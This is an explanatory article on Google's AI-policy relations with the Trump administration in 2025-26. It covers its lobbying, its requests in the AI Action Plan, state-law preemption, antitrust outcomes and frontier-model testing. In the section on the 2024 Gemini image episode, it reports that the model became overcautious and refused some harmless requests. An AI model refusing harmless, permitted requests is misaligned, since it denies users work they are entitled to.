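# Google's relations with the Trump administration on AI policy in 2025

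## Google's standing in Washington at the start of 2025

Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, makes the Gemini AI models and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses. It is among the few companies that train frontier models, the most capable general AI models. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, his administration set out to replace Joe Biden's AI policy with one it called pro-innovation, meaning that it put AI development and adoption ahead of new regulation. Over the following months, Google asked the administration for lighter rules, a single federal standard in place of differing state laws, more energy for data centers and faster government purchasing. The White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended over 90 federal actions, on 23 July 2025. Google later sold Gemini to federal agencies for $0.47 per agency.

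Google began 2025 on bad terms with the incoming Trump administration. Trump had threatened to prosecute the company, the Justice Department wanted a court to break off parts of it, and several of Trump's advisers regarded Gemini as proof that Silicon Valley built its politics into its products.

### Who speaks for Google, and to whom

Google's lawyers, lobbyists and policy staff work in Google Global Affairs. Kent Walker, President of Global Affairs at Google and Alphabet, leads the group and signs many of the posts that set out Google's positions. Karan Bhatia, a former official in George W. Bush's administration, headed government affairs and public policy in 2025. Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of both companies, usually spoke for Google on investment, especially in data centers and the power to run them.

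Google has relied on Republicans with Senate connections for its Washington lobbying. Mark Isakowitz ran government affairs for the United States and Canada from 2019 to 2025, then left to become chief of staff to a Republican senator. His successor, John Connell, had been chief of staff to another Republican senator, Todd Young, according to Axios' *Google taps Sen. Todd Young chief for top government affairs role* (2026). In August 2026 Google was moving a team of roughly 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind, its research laboratory, into Walker's Global Affairs organization. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence by being so close to the lobbyists, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

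Two government offices matter most here. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) collected comments for the AI Action Plan. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, agreed on the price of Gemini.

Both were working under a policy that Trump set in his first week. He revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 and signed a new one three days later. In the new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. He told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, and gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's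 global AI dominance", a phrase that Google quoted with approval at the start of its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), which it sent to OSTP in March. Trump also wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a line that Google had particular reason to notice.

### What Google had said about regulation before 2025

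By 2025 Google had been writing to governments about AI for years, so its requests that year can be compared with those it made in Trump's first term. In March 2020 it commented on draft guidance to federal agencies in a letter to Russell Vought, then acting director of the White House budget office and its director again from February 2025. Google agreed with the draft that agencies should avoid unnecessary barriers to AI (Google, 2020). It wanted them to weigh what would be lost by not using AI, and to try pilot programs and voluntary standards before writing rules. It considered one of the biggest risks to be that governments would hamper AI where people urgently needed it. It also warned of a "confusing global patchwork" of standards and urged agencies to lead by example in adopting AI.

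Alongside its deregulatory arguments, Google accepted in the letter that governments might sometimes need new regulatory frameworks. It also wrote at some length about unfair bias and asked the budget office to have agencies promote good practice on fairness as well as assess it.

By May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, Google was asking for legal requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Its white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined these as systems for uses that pose a material risk of significantly harming people or property, or of cutting people off from essential services. Companies would have to document each system's intended uses and known risks, have independent experts assess its risks, and disclose the results, with protection for trade secrets. The experts could be "internal or external", so a company could in principle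 use its own staff. Violators would face proportionate penalties after a chance to fix the problem. Walker (2023), in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, called AI "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well".

The same white paper contained much that would have pleased the next administration. Google wanted copyright law that allows fair use of protected works, a legal basis for training on personal data on the open web, and more public spending on research. Google also dismissed calls to halt technological advances as unlikely to succeed.

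A month later Google answered a request from the Commerce Department for views on how to hold AI developers accountable. In its filing Google opposed a new regulator. It preferred a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards body inside the department, would inform the existing regulators of banking, health care and other sectors, "rather than a 'Department of AI'", in the words that Newsio (2023) quoted from the filing. It agreed that audits and certifications could give the public some assurance, while pointing to the difficulty of carrying them out, according to Search Engine Journal. (Google later came part of the way towards a dedicated body: in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* it suggested an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI under federal oversight.)

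In July 2023, Google and other AI companies made voluntary commitments at the Biden White House, which included testing models for dangers before release and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. There was no penalty for breaking them. Google's later progress note, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, described the commitments as an extension of work the company had begun in 2014.

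In November 2023, two weeks after Biden signed his AI order, Google shifted its emphasis toward AI's opportunities. In *An opportunity agenda for AI* (2023), Walker acknowledged the new governance frameworks but wrote that it was time to "widen the aperture". The accompanying paper was mostly about infrastructure, skills and adoption. McKay, in *Google Shares Plan How Governments Can Make AI Broadly Beneficial*, quoted Walker's case for attending to "opportunities to seize" as well as to harms. Google was using this language a year before the election, so it did not invent it for Trump.

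Google had already asked for flexible, sector-by-sector rules, fair use and faster federal adoption of AI, either from Trump's first administration or during Biden's. Those requests are therefore weak evidence that its position changed in 2025. A better test is what happened to the 2023 proposals for compulsory risk assessments, disclosure and penalties.

### The quarrel over Gemini

Trump's complaints about Google are older than generative AI. In 2018 he accused the company of rigging search results against Republicans. In September 2024 he suggested that he would have it prosecuted if he won, claiming that it favored positive coverage of his opponent, Kamala Harris (Washington Examiner, *Google becomes latest Big Tech company to dole out funds*, 2025).

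The grievance about AI dates from February 2024, when Google added a feature to its Gemini app for generating images of people. One user asked for pictures of the American Founding Fathers and got Black, Asian and Native American men. Google switched off the feature about three weeks after launch. Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice president responsible, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of a football player may want to see more than one ethnicity. He wrote that the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting. He added that the model had separately become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.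 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, was blunter in a note to staff that NPR reviewed, writing that some responses had "shown bias" and calling this "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024).

Trump's circle did not believe it was an accident. David Sacks, who became the president's chief AI adviser, and other venture capitalists kept bringing up the episode on podcasts and social media for more than a year, the Associated Press reported in The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*. In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen, another Trump adviser, called the result "100% intentional" and said squads of employees write such policies down and encode them.

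The two accounts partly agree. Google admitted that its staff had deliberately tuned the model towards variety, so Andreessen was right that people had made a choice. Google denied that anyone wanted the absurd results, and its conduct fits that denial, since it withdrew the feature and called the images embarrassing. Andreessen offered no document showing an instruction of the kind he described. The political effect did not depend on who was right. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies, and the Associated Press traced its ideas to Andreessen's circle, whose anger had centered on the Gemini images.

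### Gifts, visits and lobbying

Pichai had begun trying to repair Google's relationship with Trump before the election. Trump said Pichai called him in October 2024 to praise his campaign stop at a McDonald's and told him it was one of the biggest events Google had ever had. Pichai congratulated Trump after the election and visited Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, in December. Quartz reported that before that meeting, Pichai expressed enthusiasm for working on a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

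On 6 January 2025 Google gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The Washington Examiner, citing Politico, put Google's gifts for the inaugurations after the 2016 and 2020 elections at $285,000, so the new gift was at least three and a half times the one in 2017. A spokesperson told CNBC that Google had donated to past inaugurals and that its YouTube livestream of the ceremony also followed earlier practice, NBC Miami reported. Google probably gave more than in the past to match other technology donors. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft each gave $1 million, as did the heads of OpenAI and Apple personally. The fund had reached a record $170 million before the inauguration.

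On 29 September 2025 YouTube, which Google owns, agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had filed in 2021 over the suspension of his account after the attack on the Capitol. YouTube did not admit wrongdoing. On Trump's behalf, $22 million was to go to a trust for the National Mall to help fund a new White House ballroom. The rest was to go to other plaintiffs. Meta and X had already settled similar suits with him.

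Alphabet's lobbying spending also rose, though less dramatically. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the tech industry's influence, reports in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* that Alphabet spent $16.62 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly 12% more than in 2024. Its totals come from federal disclosures. The increase continued in 2026, with $4.13 million in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and $5.3 million in the second, according to Issue One.

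These figures are less certain than they look. Bloomberg's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Alphabet's 2025 total at only $13.10 million. Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, and Bloomberg may have counted only Google's own reports. Google spent $3.4 million in the last quarter, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), a rate that would give a similar annual total. Both totals also omit the value of lobbying by top executives, which dropped out of the disclosures after Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a new subsidiary, Google Client Services LLC, in early 2020. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* explains that, on Google's reading of the law, the parent company then no longer had to register. Bloomberg Law's *Google Finds Workaround for Lobbying Rules That Omits Big Bosses* (2025) also described the omission. The totals are therefore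 a poor guide to Google's lobbying in 2025, when its chief executive courted the president in person.

Google's lobbying disclosures don't show what share of its spending went to AI, because the form has room for only one total expense figure. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, Google listed generative AI, chip exports and energy permitting alongside online advertising, child safety, tax and antitrust law.

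### The antitrust cases

Google had far more at stake in court than in any AI rule then under discussion. The Justice Department had sued it in October 2020, during Trump's first term, over its dominance in search, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally held a monopoly in search and text advertising. Search advertising brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue that year. In November 2024 the department, still under Biden, asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and give up its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department had filed a second case in 2023 over the software that places advertisements on websites. Google lost that case in April 2025, and the government sought the sale of its advertising exchange.

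On 7 March 2025, Trump's Justice Department told Mehta that it no longer wanted to force Google to sell its AI investments and would settle for advance notice of future ones. It still wanted Google to sell Chrome. On 2 September, Mehta refused to order that sale. He barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts for search and the Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying companies such as Apple for placement. He gave weight to the competition that search now faced from AI chatbots.

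No public evidence links either outcome to the positions Google took on AI policy. The department made its concession six days before Google sent its March submission. It said a ban could have unintended consequences in a fast-moving field, and Anthropic had already asked the court for a hearing to argue against a forced sale. The September decision was made by a judge with life tenure whom Barack Obama had appointed, and the department had argued before him for the harsher remedy. In February 2026, after Google appealed, the department also appealed. Trump had already voiced doubts about a breakup in October 2024, when he said that China was afraid of Google.

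On 4 September 2025, two days after Mehta's ruling, Trump hosted technology executives for dinner at the White House and congratulated Pichai on the result. Pichai thanked the administration for a "constructive dialogue" that had helped resolve the case, and he also praised the AI Action Plan at the dinner. The exchange invites suspicion of a private understanding, and such understandings leave few documents. Pichai's remark shows that Google and the administration had talked about the case, but not that AI policy was part of the conversation. The most the Justice Department is known to have conceded by then was the point about AI investments.

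## What Google asked for and what the AI Action Plan gave it

Google made most of its requests in a 12-page submission to OSTP on 13 March 2025. It asked for more energy for data centers, lighter chip export rules, access to copyrighted work for training, government testing of frontier models, preemption of state AI laws, easier procurement, and American pressure on foreign governments that regulate AI. Four months later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) included much of this but did not address some requests.

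### Borrowed language

Google borrowed much of its opening language from the administration. It quoted the January order's line about AI dominance and Vice President JD Vance's call to "catch lightning in a bottle", and it looked forward to a "golden era of opportunity". It wrote that "for too long, AI policymaking has paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and that this was starting to change under the new administration.

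The Vance quotation came from his speech at the Paris AI summit in February, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Google did not mention another part of the speech, in which he mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black, a clear reference to Gemini.

Google's blog post about the submission was a little cooler, apparently because Google meant its warmest language for the officials who would read the full document. The post kept the Vance quotation but changed "golden era" to "new era" and dropped the complaint about attention to risks.

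Google also wanted the Patent and Trademark Office to keep hearing challenges to patents granted in error. Large technology companies value this procedure because they are often sued over patents. Google argued that foreign entities could use bad patents to "block and bottleneck American AI innovation", and that US patent grants to China had grown by over 30% in a year. The plan contains nothing on patents, and during 2025 the office refused more such challenges on discretionary grounds.

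### Requests and results

The table compares five of Google's requests with the plan's recommendations and with the orders Trump signed the same day. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text of the recommendations.

| Matter | Google's request, March 2025 | Plan or order, 23 July 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and permitting | Reform of permitting and transmission; closer links between regional grids | "Make Federal lands available for data center construction"; fewer environmental reviews; an order to speed up federal permits | Federal permitting became easier, but states and grid operators kept their say over power lines and connections |
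| Chip export controls | "Balanced" controls; changes to the January 2025 rule, which burdened cloud companies | "Full-stack AI export packages" for allies; new controls on chipmaking parts | Commerce had already dropped the January rule in May 2025. In December Trump allowed some chip sales to China |
| Copyright and training data | Fair use and exceptions for text and data mining | Nothing on copyright | Trump backed the industry's position in a speech, which changed no law |
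| Government testing of frontier models | Voluntary tests led by Commerce, which other countries would accept | Tests "in partnership with frontier AI developers", led by CAISI | Google DeepMind signed a testing agreement in May 2026; a confidential review framework followed in August |
| Foreign AI rules | Opposition to "restrictive foreign AI barriers" | "Vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation | Google said a week later that it would sign the EU's code of practice |

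### Energy

Google called a possible lack of new energy supply the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term. It cited a projection that power demand from AI data centers would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It asked for faster permits, incentives for utilities to use existing equipment more efficiently, public tools to make investment in new generating technology less risky, and more training in the building trades.

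On 30 April 2025 Google expanded these ideas into a white paper with 15 proposals, and said it would fund training for 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices. On 15 July Porat argued for them at an energy summit in Pittsburgh that Trump attended, and endorsed his call to invest in AI and the energy to run it. She announced that Google would invest $25 billion over two years in data centers and AI infrastructure across the region served by PJM, the largest US grid operator. Google also agreed to buy more than $3 billion of electricity from two hydropower plants in Pennsylvania.

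The $25 billion is weak evidence of what policy achieved. Alphabet had told investors in February, before it made any of these requests, that it planned about $75 billion of capital spending in 2025. Much of the Pittsburgh money would probably have gone into data centers somewhere anyway.

The White House gave Google most of what it could have hoped for on permits. The plan recommends new exemptions from environmental review for data centers and wider use of an existing fast track for large projects. Trump's permitting order covered data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants and power lines that serve them. The plan is vaguer about the grid. It recommends exploring better equipment and drawing up a "strategic blueprint", but does not take up Google's request for closer links between regional grids.

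The two sides also differed on fuel. The White House promised to reject "radical climate dogma", wanted to stop power plants from closing early, and gave priority to sources that operators can turn up on demand. The head of the National Mining Association took this as recognition that coal plants were essential to American AI. Google aimed to run on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030, but its submission mentions neither climate nor any particular fuel. The omission kept Google out of a quarrel with the administration, perhaps deliberately.

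### Chips and exports

The export rule that worried Google was the AI Diffusion rule, issued in Biden's last week in office. It capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could import and limited how much computing power American cloud companies could place abroad. Google said it supported the rule's security goals but that the rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It promised a fuller analysis by the comment deadline of 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule.

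Google can't take much credit for this. Nvidia and other companies had also attacked the rule, and Janet Egan wrote in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan by researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS, that it had "sparked backlash from allies and partners".

The White House wanted to sell American technology to most countries rather than cap their access to it. In his export order of 23 July, Trump told the Commerce Department to set up a program for groups of companies that would offer foreign buyers chips, data centers, models and applications as a package. Google makes its own AI chips, runs a cloud business and trains Gemini, so it could supply more of that package than almost any competitor.

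The plan was stricter about exports to adversaries. It recommended new controls on components for chipmaking machines and proposed using location checks on advanced chips to catch smuggling. Google had asked for better funding for the bureau that enforces export controls, including for its work against smuggling, but not for new controls. In December 2025, Trump moved toward looser controls, saying that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. Google had not asked for this in its submission.

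### Copyright and visas

Google argued that fair use, which permits some copying without a license, lets AI systems learn from public material "without significantly impacting rightsholders". It offered no evidence for this claim, although authors and publishers were disputing it in court. It also wanted exemptions in privacy law for publicly available information.

The White House left copyright out of the plan. But in his launch speech, Trump sympathized with the industry's wish to train on copyrighted content without permission or payment, according to Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025). The omission probably did Google little harm, because the plan only makes recommendations to federal agencies, and courts decide what counts as fair use. Google did better on government data. It had asked agencies to release more datasets, and the White House recommended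 opening up federal data for research and building large collections of scientific data.

Google fared worst on immigration. It had asked agencies to use their existing powers to help companies recruit and keep foreign AI experts. The plan does not recommend this, and in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

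### Why Google wanted the government to test its models

Near the end of its March submission, under a heading about promoting "pro-innovation approaches" abroad, Google asked the government to do more, although the first few pages read like a request to be left alone. It wrote that rapid progress, including progress toward artificial general intelligence, showed the need for new federal efforts. For the most capable systems, it wanted the administration to identify capabilities that could threaten national security and to work with industry on safeguards.

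Google thought the government should be able to test models itself in areas where it has expertise that companies lack, such as national security, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This makes sense because a company has little access to classified knowledge about weapons and cannot easily judge how much a model would help someone build one. The Commerce Department and its standards institute would create voluntary evaluations, write guidelines for security and for "responsible scaling", research safety benchmarks and mitigations, and help private testers get started.

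Google then proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, which it summed up as "test once, run everywhere". A company whose model had capabilities critical to national security would work with its own government on narrow, rigorous tests. Other countries would accept the results and let the model into their markets without testing it themselves.

Google had an obvious commercial interest in a single examination in Washington, which would be cheaper than a series of them in Brussels, London and elsewhere. In the same submission, it complained about foreign governments that might require "duplicative pre-deployment testing". It also wrote that governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models, so it wanted the tests without a power to block a model that did badly.

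Google also recommended keeping the existing risk-management rules for AI in national security, including their restrictions on use and minimum safeguards. Those rules dated from the Biden administration, whose approach Trump was then dismantling. Google had no need to bring them up if it only wanted to please the new administration or have fewer rules, so the commercial motive doesn't fully explain its recommendations.

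The White House largely agreed to the domestic part. In June 2025 the Commerce Department had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks and recommended hiring leading researchers to do it. LawAI, a legal research group, said that ensuring the government had the staff, expertise and authority for this work should be a bipartisan priority. The plan contains no arrangement for other countries to accept American evaluation results, the part of Google's request that would have saved it the most trouble.

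### From voluntary tests to a confidential framework

Google signed up for the testing it had proposed later than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made agreements with the institute in August 2024. CAISI announced an agreement with Google DeepMind on 5 May 2026, along with ones with Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The government can test models before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

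By then the administration was considering something tougher. Company sources told Axios (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026) that the laboratories were cooperating with a White House effort and saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks objected. He signed a weaker version with a voluntary 30-day review window on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order, as quoted by Fortune (2026), rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

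Under the resulting framework, developers can give the government early access to models with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and agencies evaluate them against classified benchmarks before wider release, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials discussed the framework with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The officials said they would not publish it.

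People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy complained about the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune that it was "baffling" to keep the rules private. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than Biden's policy. Semafor also reported that some in the industry worried that companies not at the briefing, which Google attended, would not volunteer for a process they knew too little about.

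This falls well short of Google's proposal for tests that foreign governments could rely on, since those governments seem unlikely to rely on benchmarks they aren't allowed to see. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and it was unclear whether it let companies share their models with other governments. If it doesn't, American companies would have no other government to turn to. "Home government" testing could then be compulsory in that sense, without giving them the recognition abroad that was supposed to come with it.

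In September 2026, after a meeting with Trump, Google signed a further voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The commitment has four points and centers on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. As the phrase "morally binding" suggests, the companies took on no legal duty.

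The independence of the government's testers also came into question. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported in November that the White House had asked officials at Commerce's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to report informally to one of its offices. The center appears to be CAISI under a new name. Google had asked for Commerce to lead on testing and for the work to be scientifically rigorous, and both are harder to guarantee if the testers answer to the president's staff.

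### How Google received the plan

The day after the launch, the White House published dozens of tributes in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). They include tributes from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, IBM and xAI, but none from Google, Microsoft or OpenAI.

Google's absence from the list is weak evidence that it disapproved of the plan. The White House chose the quotations, and it is unclear whether Google issued its own statement on 23 or 24 July. Alphabet's executives also had other things to announce on 23 July, when the company reported its quarterly results and raised its planned capital spending for the year to about $85 billion. Six weeks later, Pichai praised the plan in front of Trump. Microsoft and OpenAI were also missing from the list, so treating absence as disapproval would mean that they disapproved too.

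Google's trade groups quickly praised the plan. NetChoice, which counts Google among its members, according to Tech Brew (2025), welcomed its "focus on red tape reduction". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which also represents Google, praised many parts of the plan but told Axios (2025) that the accompanying order on "woke AI" was ambiguous and unhelpful. Companies often let trade groups criticize a president for them, but there is no evidence that Google asked the group to do so.

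The overlap between Google's requests and the plan does not prove that Google shaped it. OSTP received more than 10,000 comments. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, and an association of wholesale distributors said it was glad the plan included several of its ideas. Permitting reform, exports and government testing were popular requests, and the plan would probably have included them even if Google had never written to OSTP.

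### The European code

Google directed its complaint about foreign rules largely at the European Union. In its March submission, it criticized the broad disclosure requirements "contemplated in the EU" and urged the US government to deter foreign measures that held back American companies. In the plan, the White House likewise complained of "burdensome regulations" and vague "codes of conduct" from international bodies.

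A week later Google agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code is meant to help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which placed new obligations on providers of these models from 2 August 2025. It covers transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. The European Commission published the final version on 10 July and formally endorsed it on 1 August, after Google's announcement. Meta had refused to sign on 18 July. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the law.

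Walker announced on 30 July that Google would join "several other companies, including U.S. model providers", in adhering to the EU's AI Code of Practice (PPC Land, 2025). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had also backed the code. Walker wrote that the final version was closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but he remained critical of its effect on competitiveness, as Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* noted. He worried about departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

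The AI Act bound Google whether or not it signed the code, and signing offered a more predictable way to comply, so its signature did not mean that it now supported European regulation. Still, Meta faced the same law and refused to sign, which fitted the administration's hostility to European rules much better. Google was willing to ask the administration for help against those rules, but not to confront the EU itself.

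## Google and the effort to override state AI laws

In its March submission, Google asked the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models", meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Google called this "properly a federal prerogative" and wanted a single national framework for frontier models, focused on national security. It also asked for a national approach to privacy law.

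The moratorium that Congress took up two months later would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for years without replacing them with federal rules. It would also have reached far beyond frontier models, to state laws on deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. Google is on record supporting preemption within a federal framework, but it does not appear to have publicly endorsed the moratorium.

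In practice the two were closer than they sound, because the federal framework Google proposed would have required little. It called for voluntary tests for frontier models and, for AI applications, existing rules for each sector, with direct intervention "only where demonstrably necessary". If Congress had enacted this, frontier developers would have lost their state obligations and gained hardly any federal ones. OpenAI was more open about this. Fortune (2025) reported that it wanted a narrow, voluntary framework that would override state laws, with companies letting the government test their models and getting contracts and warnings about security threats in return.

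### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to keep the ban. INCOMPAS, a trade group for internet and telecommunications companies, was the public face of the campaign, and the four companies declined to comment.

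Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) also describes companies mostly leaving the public argument to INCOMPAS and the US Chamber of Commerce. It names Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, as backers that made the ban a top priority. It quotes a Microsoft vice president on the danger of 50 conflicting state approaches but does not mention Google.

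The evidence that Google lobbied for the moratorium therefore comes mainly from the Financial Times. Its report is plausible, because a trade group lets a company press for an unpopular measure without defending it in its own name, and this measure was very unpopular. But lobbying through a group also hides what each member wanted. Google may have pushed for the moratorium as written or only been willing to let INCOMPAS do so.

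The ban split the Republicans. Democrats were united against the tax bill, so Republicans could lose only three of their own senators, and at least four told Bloomberg they had reservations. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep her state's law protecting musicians and artists from unauthorized AI use. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the ban would stop states from protecting their citizens. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the ban by letting states keep general laws that also apply to AI, such as those on consumer protection. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

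Three weeks later, the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. This was much less than Google had asked for, since it left every state law in force.

### The order of December 2025

In early December, Republicans tried again to get preemption into the annual defense bill and failed. Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December.

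Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law conflicts with existing federal regulations, unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of burdensome state laws. It also had to announce conditions under which states with such laws would lose money from a federal broadband program, and other agencies were to look for grants they could attach similar conditions to. Two White House advisers were to draft a proposal for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. They were not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or state governments' own purchasing, according to Arroyo (2025) in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*.

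Trump needed that federal law because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order is mostly an instruction to the president's own officials. It can direct them to challenge a state law in court, where a judge decides whether the law is valid, or to withhold grants, but only where Congress has left them room to add conditions. Until a court or Congress acts, the state law stands. Trump conceded this in the order, which commits the administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard".

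An order can still intimidate legislators. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to lawmakers in Utah, a Republican state, calling an AI transparency bill there "unfixable". JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) describes this as the first known case of the White House directly pressing a state legislator on AI policy.

Google's role in bringing about the order is less clear. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) calls the order the culmination of months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, but gives no details of Google's part and quotes nobody from the company. Google does not appear to have commented publicly on the order. It had an obvious reason to want state AI laws limited, but in March it had asked for legislation, which is a firmer way to limit them than lawsuits and threats to withhold broadband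 funding.

The White House published its proposal for Congress on 20 March 2026. The four-page document had no legal force, as Gibson Dunn's *Toward a National AI Policy* (2026) notes. Under the proposal, Congress would override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", a phrase that leaves wide room for dispute. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls the document "thin on details".

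### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of preemption usually first cite the cost of complying with different state laws. In March 2025, state legislatures had more than 781 AI bills pending, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). A developer typically releases one model for the whole country, so it must either track every state's rules or build to the strictest. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, argued that a national standard would benefit smaller technology companies, which presumably have fewer lawyers to handle compliance. But the number of pending bills overstates the problem, because most state bills never become law.

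Google's national security argument is better. State governments, like companies, have little access to the classified knowledge needed to judge weapons risks, so the argument supports Google's request on frontier models fairly well. But it hardly supports the moratorium, because those risks are only a small part of what states regulate. Whether a company may clone a Tennessee singer's voice, for example, has nothing to do with national security.

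Critics mainly objected that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that Trump's order did "nothing to address the real and documented harms" of AI systems. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, accused the White House of shielding big corporations. The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas also disagreed with Trump over the order.

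Sacks replied that he did want federal rules, provided they were "moderate and innovation-friendly". That was a promise about a future law, and companies already free of state rules would have less reason to help pass one. Cruz's answer, that general laws would still apply, is stronger, since fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. However, general laws are often enforced after someone has been harmed, while many AI laws require precautions beforehand.

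### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that partly addressed the objection. For three years, the bill would bar states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

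On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill developed from the same framework. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

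The June draft was close to what Google had requested in March 2025. It would have overridden state laws on developing models, left states free to regulate many uses of AI, and supplied a federal framework. It differed from Google's request in that the bar on state laws would expire and the federal duties would be compulsory.

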